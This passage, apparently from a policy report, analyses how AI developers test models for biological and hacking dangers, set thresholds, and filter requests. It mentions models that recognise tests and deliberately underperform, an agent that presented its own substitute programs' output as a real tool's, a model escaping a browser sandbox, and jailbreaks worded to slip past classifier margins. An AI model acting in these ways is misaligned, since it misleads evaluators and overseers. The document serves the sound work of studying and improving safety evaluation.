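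*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices attempted difficult biology questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, and those with language models did better than those without on seven. Four of the benchmarks also had scores from human experts, who had the internet but no language models. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of those four.

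Overall, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

The samples were small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the questions for six of the benchmarks, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the longer problems, usually one each. Hundreds of answers from the same ten people are weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from hundreds of people. The participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

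### Why both studies can be right

The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62 and the other study's begins at 2.63. The two studies measured different tasks, growing a virus and answering questions about one, so the gap between their intervals is not a contradiction.

A model that is excellent at finding information adds little if people can eventually find it without the model. Suppose 90% of novices with only the internet would come up with a workable plan within eight weeks. Even a model that gave everyone a perfect plan could increase the number who finish by at most a ninth. The same model could make a much larger difference on a single question with a time limit.

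One result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. Language models gave novices no advantage on only one benchmark, and there the novices had been given the scientific paper the task was based on. Those with only the internet scored 0.58 and those with models scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the models' main advantage, although they also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

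Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The study that CSIS cites found a large benefit on written protocols, which fall somewhere between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

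Robots may make hands-on skill less of an obstacle. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design DNA fragments, evade DNA suppliers' screening, and write programs for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In follow-up experiments, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o4-mini too, so a model that gives a novice little help at the bench may be much more useful to someone who has a robot.

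### What the laboratory trial could have missed

The trial was too small given how few people succeeded. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of people would finish without language models and 40% with them, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

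We can use these figures to treat the trial as a detector and estimate its d′. Assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate, its d′ was about 1.3 for models that double the odds and 2.3 for models that triple them. To catch 90% of the models that double the odds, the trial would have to flag about half of the models that make no difference. Raising its d′ to 3 for models that double the odds would take more than 800 participants. The trial was one of the largest and most careful of its kind, and these estimates include only the error from having too few participants.

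"No significant difference" is therefore not evidence of safety by itself, because a small enough study will nearly always get that result. The counts do provide some evidence. Given nine completions, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as likely if models have no effect as if they double the odds, and about six times as likely as if they triple them. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 30% after seeing this split. That would be reassuring if the response were very burdensome, but in the worked example a 0.2% chance of danger was enough to justify safeguards.

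Doubling the odds of success also matters more when many people try. If 1,000 novices attempted the work and 6.6% succeeded without a model, doubling the odds would add nearly 60 successes. If only one or two people in the world were trying, it would probably add none.

The trial also tested models that are now well out of date. Participants worked mostly with models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released about a year later, had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By the time researchers have recruited participants, run a long trial and analysed the results, developers have to make decisions about newer models.

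Newer trials are often smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of its model Beam in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and had too few participants for a statistically significant result. It also compared Beam with Kimi K3, another company's model, to measure how much Beam would add to what people could already get. A very dangerous model could pass that test if an equally dangerous one were already available.

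### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. If testers do it badly, the model looks safer than it is. They may write poor instructions, give the model too little time or too few tools, or mistake a refusal to answer for an inability. Kaur points out that one reproducible success proves a model is capable of something, whereas any number of failures may only reflect how the testers ran the test.

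Ordinary users often fail to elicit what a language model can do. On several benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues, language models alone outscored the novices using them. In one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 by itself and the assisted novices scored 0.25. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a photograph to the model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A trial with untrained users shows fairly well what such people would do today, but may greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could learn to do.

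Testers can also give models too little computing time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, questioned a task in which the model designed RNA sequences. The model was allowed a million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that human participants had received two to ten times as many resources. They still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

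Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

An evaluation result that was right at release can become wrong later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people keep finding better ways to use a model after release, and that new tools may let it pass a test it once failed. Someone could also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin below the danger level and repeating tests, though neither will reveal an ability the tests don't cover.

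### Why tests flag harmless models

Knowledge tests can overstate practical skill, as the two biology studies suggest. The problem worsens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that recent models all score near or above the level meant to indicate danger. The benchmark then flags nearly every new model, whether or not it is dangerous.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly a test can stop ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had treated a score above the human expert average of 0.221 on a set of virology questions as notable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Anthropic had also used a set of programming and research tasks to show that models could not yet greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview beat the best human scores on all of these tasks, so the set "no longer provides evidence" that a model lacks this ability. In a later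 test of whether it could manipulate people, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds, but the company cautioned that the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets.

When automated tests stop being informative, developers rely more on expert judgment. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought its biology and chemistry assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemistry. They also objected that no independent group had checked the assessment. Experts know things a benchmark can't measure, but a panel that small could reach a different conclusion if one or two members changed.

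Running more tests also produces more false alarms, because each test can flag a harmless model by mistake. Suppose a developer runs ten tests whose errors are independent, and each test flags 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The next table compares three ways to combine the results.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
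| At least one test is positive | 99.9% | 40% |
| At least one test is positive, with stricter cut-offs (each flags 0.5% of harmless models) | 86% | 5% |
| At least three tests are positive | 95% | 1% |

Statisticians often use the stricter cut-offs when they make many comparisons, and Gupta and colleagues did so in the Amazon study. Requiring several positive results works better in this example, but only because a dangerous model has an even chance of testing positive on each test. If the danger lay in a single skill that only one test measured, a rule requiring three positive results would usually miss it. Errors on real tests also tend to occur together, since a model that has memorised textbooks will do well on all the knowledge tests.

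Evaluation results often conflict. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's cut-off of 0.80. But when biologists with PhDs used the model in a trial to write protocols for recovering a virus, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors, and only an average below 1.8 would have raised an alarm. Mixed results like these can put a model in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

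Small samples also make the results hard to interpret. Biologists who used Opus 4.6 for the same kind of task made 6.6 critical errors on average, compared with 5.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.5. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to finish, so the difference may not mean that the newer model was less helpful.

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) said the team had tried to combine thresholds for separate skills such as hacking, planning and deceiving people, but the result was "really a big mess" that they felt unable to defend. The team then turned to more realistic tests of whole tasks, such as whether a model could sabotage a software project without a supervisor noticing. Duvenaud admitted that even these tests did not show where to set a threshold.

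### When testing falls behind

A developer also needs to detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others.

In the model, danger runs along a scale from 0 to 10, and newer AI systems are higher on it. Each part of the scale has its own test sensitivity, the rate at which tests there detect a system that has reached that level. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests can miss an ability but never produce a false positive, so the estimate can only err by being too low. If test sensitivity is the same everywhere, the average shortfall soon settles at 1 divided by the sensitivity, so the estimate averages half a point too low at a sensitivity of 2 and two points too low at 0.5.

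The chance of missing a system that has crossed a danger threshold depends on how much testing covers the levels between the threshold and the system's true level:

chance of a miss = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

If the threshold is at 5, the system has reached 10 and sensitivity is 0.5, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If sensitivity varies, the exponent is the sum of the contributions from each part of the scale. The next table assumes that the developer tests thoroughly only up to level 6 and that sensitivity above that is 0.1. The delay covers only crossings that the tests eventually detect, and it assumes that AI systems move up one point per period.

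| Testing | Sensitivity | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale, threshold at 5 | 2 | almost none | 0.5 periods |
| Whole scale, threshold at 5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| Up to level 6, threshold at 5 | 2 | about 10% | just under 0.5 periods |
| Up to level 6, threshold at 5 | 0.5 | about 40% | 1.3 periods |
| Up to level 6, threshold well above 6 | either | over 80% | about 1 period |

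These numbers are invented, but they show why tests that work well for current abilities may give little protection against future ones. The average delay can also look reassuringly short when most crossings go undetected, because it includes only the detected ones. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current level of ability and tests for much more dangerous abilities. A developer that tests only for the most severe dangers will have a poor idea of how close its models are to them.

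Competition makes gaps more likely, because companies put most of their resources into releasing products and faster progress leaves less time to write new tests. Even when a test detects a danger promptly, Bova and colleagues describe how a developer facing a deadline might dismiss the warning as a false positive and then design further tests to justify the dismissal. That excuse would be easier to believe if earlier warnings really had been false alarms.

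The model leaves out false positives to keep the mathematics simple. If tests could overstate danger, taking the highest result from many tests would push the estimate up, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. More testing would then shorten delays but produce more false alarms, unless the developer required confirmation before acting.

### Estimating accuracy without a catastrophe

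To measure an evaluation's hit rate and false-alarm rate, a developer needs some models known to be dangerous and others known to be harmless. No AI-assisted biological catastrophe has occurred that would show a model to be dangerous, but that doesn't show that existing models are harmless. Even if one did occur, a developer could learn very little about either rate from a single catastrophe.

A developer can instead check inexpensive tests, such as benchmarks, against better ones, such as laboratory trials. If several models have gone through both, the developer can count how often the benchmark flagged a model that gave people no measurable help in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic simulations in this way to decide what benchmark score should cause concern.

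But errors in the better test will distort the comparison. Suppose a benchmark correctly flags 100 models, each of which doubles a novice's odds of success. Trials as weak as the one in Cambridge would confirm only about 36 of those alarms, and the other 64 would look false. Raising the benchmark's threshold to eliminate those 64 would make it worse, because they were correct.

Gupta and colleagues set some of their cut-offs by the success rate of known attempts at such attacks, which provides a rough comparison. Specialists thought the model-assisted radiological plans were more likely to succeed than those attempts, and the biological plans less likely. However, nobody carried out the plans, so these estimates were only the specialists' opinions. Such opinions call for some caution, since experts and forecasters overestimated both how many novices would finish in the laboratory trial and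 how much language models would help.

Researchers can learn more about misses by retesting old models with better prompts or tools. If they find a dangerous ability that the original tests didn't, the first result was a miss, and they can count such cases across many models without waiting for anyone to misuse one. They can also train a model in a harmless but equally specialised skill and see whether testers who don't know about it can find it. Both methods would measure how well testers detect an ability, but not whether the ability leads to harm. They could therefore give a developer a d′ for its tests, but not the probability that a model flagged by those tests is dangerous.

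## What happened when AI developers chose caution under uncertainty?

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer can treat it as if it had. Anthropic and OpenAI both used this approach, called precautionary classification, several times between May 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology. It relaxed those filters within two months, but the precautionary classifications stayed in place.

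### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for any earlier model, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or that the company could not yet confirm was well below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but it thought the next ones might, so it had started preparing early.

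Anthropic used classifiers to block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected the classifiers to moderately increase computing use and to block some legitimate questions. If later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the new protections, Anthropic might remove or adjust them.

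OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. On questions about practical know-how, it scored in the top fifth of PhD-level experts but didn't beat the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio, an outside testing group, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. When it couldn't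 install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Seven experts who tried it thought that it could greatly help graduate students, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model over it. This is a good reason for caution, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may never see a step large enough to set off an alarm. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 a month later.

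### Hacking tests that can clear a model but not convict it

OpenAI extended precautionary classification to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and applied it again to GPT-5.4 in March. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains the method. OpenAI studied severely harmful past cyberattacks and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to break into systems, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each one.

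OpenAI can clear a model that falls short on any of the three benchmarks, because it probably lacks something an attacker needs. But a model that passes all three may still be harmless, because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders watching for intruders. GPT-5.4 completed 11 of the 15 network scenarios and met all three canary thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High in hacking, although it admitted that it "cannot be certain" the model had the ability.

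Tests like these produce false alarms by design, in return for fewer misses. They will miss few dangerous models if severe harm requires all three skills. But an attacker who found a way to do severe harm without one of those skills could use a model that OpenAI had cleared.

OpenAI's next hacking alarm turned out to be true. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

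Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In other expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, although some of the pause in training was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. It released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

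OpenAI could settle the question in weeks because a working break-in on a test machine directly proves ability and hurts nobody. The alarms about biology have stayed unverified for much longer, probably because nobody can safely build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's instructions work.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and admitted that part of the original plan had failed. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, and that the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models instead entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial with novices hadn't settled the question either.

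Anthropic added safeguards to its own models despite its uncertainty, but it conceded that this uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action across the industry.

The difference comes from how burdensome each response is. In the earlier table of invented responses, a 0.2% chance was enough to justify a short delay, but lasting restrictions needed 40%. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model could help novices build a weapon. That can easily justify one company running a classifier but fall far short of justifying a law that binds everyone. Announcing a precautionary classification does not raise the 5%. If a developer issues a warning at a low probability, governments learn only that the probability is not negligible.

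Anthropic also expected caution to become harder. Acting alone, it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it thought the requirements of higher levels might be impossible for any company to meet by itself. A report by RAND, an American research institute, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The revised policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

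### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic applied both thresholds to a new model, which it released as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted organisations. The *System Card* (2026) for the two versions shows that Anthropic placed the burden of proof differently for each threshold.

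For known weapons, Anthropic would count the model as dangerous "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". A reassuring result could do little to overturn that default. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below both Anthropic's cut-off and Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, rather than to a real loss of ability. That may well be correct, but it is hard to see what score on this test would have changed the classification.

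For new weapons, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, although it was "near the border". The best evidence that it had crossed came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

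Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

If Anthropic had used the CB-1 default for CB-2, a model near the border would have counted as over it. The difference is defensible because the safeguards for known weapons were already running, so a false alarm about CB-1 added little burden, while defending against states that want new weapons is much harder. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined state would have a "significant chance" of getting access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. But the company also benefits from demanding more proof of the dangers it would find hardest to address, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

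Anthropic compromised by adding new biology filters to Fable 5 without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes this as a grey-area decision on which the official thresholds give little guidance.

### Why the classifications have lasted

Neither company reversed a precautionary classification in any of these system cards. OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology in March 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, described earlier models as "conservatively treated" as CB-1, and Anthropic continued the practice.

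Meanwhile, the evidence about new weapons had become slightly more reassuring. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists, the specialist teams narrowly beat the others, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Biology experts who had tested both models rated the new one's help as equal to or worse than the old one's. Anthropic again found that the model had not reached CB-2 and again kept the extra biology safeguards.

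The lack of reversals is weak evidence that the alarms were right. To reverse one, a developer would have to show that the model is safe, and it can't do that with tests that every recent model passes. It also has little incentive to try, because keeping existing safeguards is cheaper than building them was and customers have moved on to newer and generally more capable models. The alarm about Opus 4 remains unverified. Even if Mythos 5 can help novices make a known weapon, that doesn't show that Opus 4 could a year earlier.

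### Fable 5 launches with biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

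Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried about well-funded groups doing risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5 was more accurate than specialized protein software at predicting which genetically modified viral shells would assemble correctly. This skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

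In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. A filter can block nearly all biology questions without most users noticing, because most of them ask about other subjects.

Two months later, Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". It had expected to frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

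Launching the model with nearly all biology blocked was much more cautious than launching it with the old filter, but less cautious than holding it back until a better filter was ready, since no classifier catches everything. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology partly so that it could release the model sooner for everything else.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad". People who wanted help with laboratory results, symptoms or biology homework could get the weaker model.

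The filter also hindered outside testing. Anyone who tested the public version on biology was mostly measuring Opus 4.8, so independent researchers without special access could learn little about the abilities that had led Anthropic to block the subject.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic explains its filters with a diagram that places requests along a line, from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate purpose or an attack, are just left of the clearly harmful ones. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary somewhere on the line.

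Anthropic starts blocking requests before they reach the point of being dual-use. The requests just short of that point form a safety margin, which Anthropic blocks even though it considers them very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5's hacking filter than for any earlier model, so that fewer harmful requests would get through. In signal detection terms, widening the margin lowered the alarm threshold.

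Anthropic has also published a list of what the hacking filter should do with four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
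| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, studying security logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. Attackers make dangerous requests look safe, which the usual theory assumes doesn't happen. A trick might make any request look slightly more innocent than it is. If the boundary is right at the edge of dual-use territory, that trick is enough to get dual-use help. When the boundary is set well before that edge, the trick unlocks only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway, so an attacker needs a much better disguise to get help with anything dangerous.

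Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of request. A security professional hired to break into a client's network makes high-risk dual-use requests, which the classifier is supposed to block, so Anthropic doesn't count those blocks as false positives. If only actual attackers count as a danger, blocking the professional is a false alarm. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out many of the people its classifiers inconvenience most.

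### The government orders a withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

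If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal was probably a false alarm. Attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, so withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, while all of its users lost access for 19 days. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Anthropic says that Commerce Department researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

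The wide safety margin may have contributed to the alarm. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique reached only a borderline task that the filter blocked as a precaution. But someone who sees a model answer a request it was supposed to refuse can't easily tell whether the request was dangerous or merely inside the margin. Blocking more harmless requests therefore creates more harmless breaches for people to find and worry about.

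Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the new limits as a response to the government's concerns.

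Anthropic itself said the behaviour it now blocked had given attackers nothing new, so the extra false alarms can't have prevented much harm. But they helped end the export controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". When a government can withdraw a model over one visible miss, the model's developer has a reason to block more than the danger to the public would justify.

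### Did the August update make the filter better?

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. In the company's own tests, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

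An 85% fall could come from better discrimination, a higher alarm threshold, or both, and Anthropic's explanation suggests both. Its diagram shows the boundary moving to the right, which on its own would let more harmful requests through. But Anthropic also says the classifier has become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. The next table shows why the cause matters. All its figures except the 85% are invented, and it assumes that scores follow bell curves.

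| | Harmless biology requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% | 99.9% | 1.4 |
| After the update, if only the threshold moved | 14% | 65% | 1.4 |
| After the update, with a moderately better classifier | 14% | 97% | 3.0 |
| After the update, with a classifier good enough to lose no hits | 14% | 99.9% | 4.2 |

Users would see the same improvement in all three cases. In the worst one, a third of the harmful requests would now get through.

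The way Anthropic built the new classifier makes the worst case unlikely. At launch, the filter worked almost as a detector of biology, nearly all of which is harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail with advice from a range of experts, and retrained it on new examples created from those rules. The retraining gave the classifier information about danger that the original lacked, so it probably did get better at telling dangerous biology from harmless biology. Anthropic also checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no hit rate.

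Anthropic could settle the question by running both classifiers on the same requests, which experts have already labelled harmful, dual-use or harmless. It could then adjust the old classifier's threshold until it blocked as few harmless requests as the new one, and compare how many harmful requests each caught. The test would need many harmful requests. Even if a classifier missed none, it would take about 3,000 to be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 0.1%. Some requests should be disguised, since a classifier could do well on plain ones and still be easier to fool than the other. Attackers would learn little about how to get past the filter from published overall rates.

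Fable 5.1, released in September, raises the same problem. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the model was more capable, but that the filter still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. If the margin was wider than Fable 5's, this would normally suggest that the filter had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But Anthropic had also decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so the filter had less to block.

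Reading requests more carefully is of limited help when researchers and attackers ask the same questions. Anthropic is therefore starting to check who the user is. Its Life Sciences Verification Program applies looser biology filters to approved professionals. A verified identity is a second, largely independent source of evidence, so it could help tell researchers from attackers where a better text classifier can't. Verification can also miss attackers, such as approved users with bad intentions or people using stolen accounts.

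### Who paid for the caution

Opus 4's safeguards were so narrow that most users would never have encountered them. Fable 5's biology filter covered a whole science, but a blocked user still got an answer from a capable model, and Anthropic could retrain the filter in weeks. Both responses were therefore tolerable even if the alarm behind them was false. The government's response was broad and hard for Anthropic to adjust, so it did much more harm to ordinary users, even though the worry about misuse behind it was apparently similar.

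The burden was also very uneven. Suppose a fallback costs a curious student the equivalent of ten cents, while answering a real weapon-builder adds $10 million of expected harm. If the fallback prevents all of that harm, blocking is worthwhile when more than one such request in 100 million comes from a weapon-builder. For a biologist who loses an afternoon's work worth $100, the threshold rises to one in 100,000. Real numbers could be very different, but blocking may be much harder to justify for professionals than for casual users, and professionals' questions were still falling back after August.

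The companies also got more feedback on overly strict filters than on overly strict classifications. Fable 5's users complained as soon as the filter blocked a harmless question, and Anthropic could study those complaints and 30 days of stored conversations. Users don't complain about a needlessly strict classification itself, because they see only the filters that result from it.

User complaints, however, reveal a filter's false alarms but not the attacks it misses, because attackers who get through don't report it. A company that relied on complaints alone would keep relaxing its filter until something went wrong, so it also needs to test the filter regularly with simulated attacks.

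### Cheap publicity and missing evidence

People have the most reason to suspect that an AI warning is marketing when the company loses little by issuing it. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and, in the next sentence, as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. A company that responds with only a narrow filter can get the publicity while losing almost nothing, whether or not the danger is real.

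A company's sacrifices are some evidence of whether it means what it says. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development. Anthropic made its best public model nearly useless to biologists, even though it sees biology as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. A company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to do either. The Opus 4 decision is harder to judge because Anthropic itself described the burden as reasonable. Even a large sacrifice shows only that a company is sincere, and it could still be wrong.

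A more serious criticism is that precaution can replace evidence. Anthropic says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk. This makes sense for a company that will keep the safeguards whatever the tests show, but governments deciding whether to regulate, rivals deciding whether to copy the safeguards and biologists asking for access all need to know how dangerous the model is. Anthropic found its case too weak to convince these groups.

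*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for the lack of an independent check and for introducing no new automated test for novel weapons since May 2026. Anthropic also plans to drop an older test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. That is a sound reason, but without a replacement the classification rests on less evidence each time Anthropic renews it.

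A developer could guard against this by saying, when it first issues a warning, what result would lead it to withdraw the warning. Anthropic came close in May 2025, when it said it might remove Opus 4's extra safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It did not name a test that could lead to that conclusion.

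## How can a threshold for a capability evaluation be set?

A developer can set a threshold by working backward from what it would do if the alarm sounded. If it knows roughly what would be lost by responding and how much harm the response would prevent, it can calculate how likely danger must be to justify responding, then find the test score that matches that probability. Companies have rarely worked this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes their thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, and often impossible to compare.

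### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing used to train a model. A capability threshold is something the model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum amount by which a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack.

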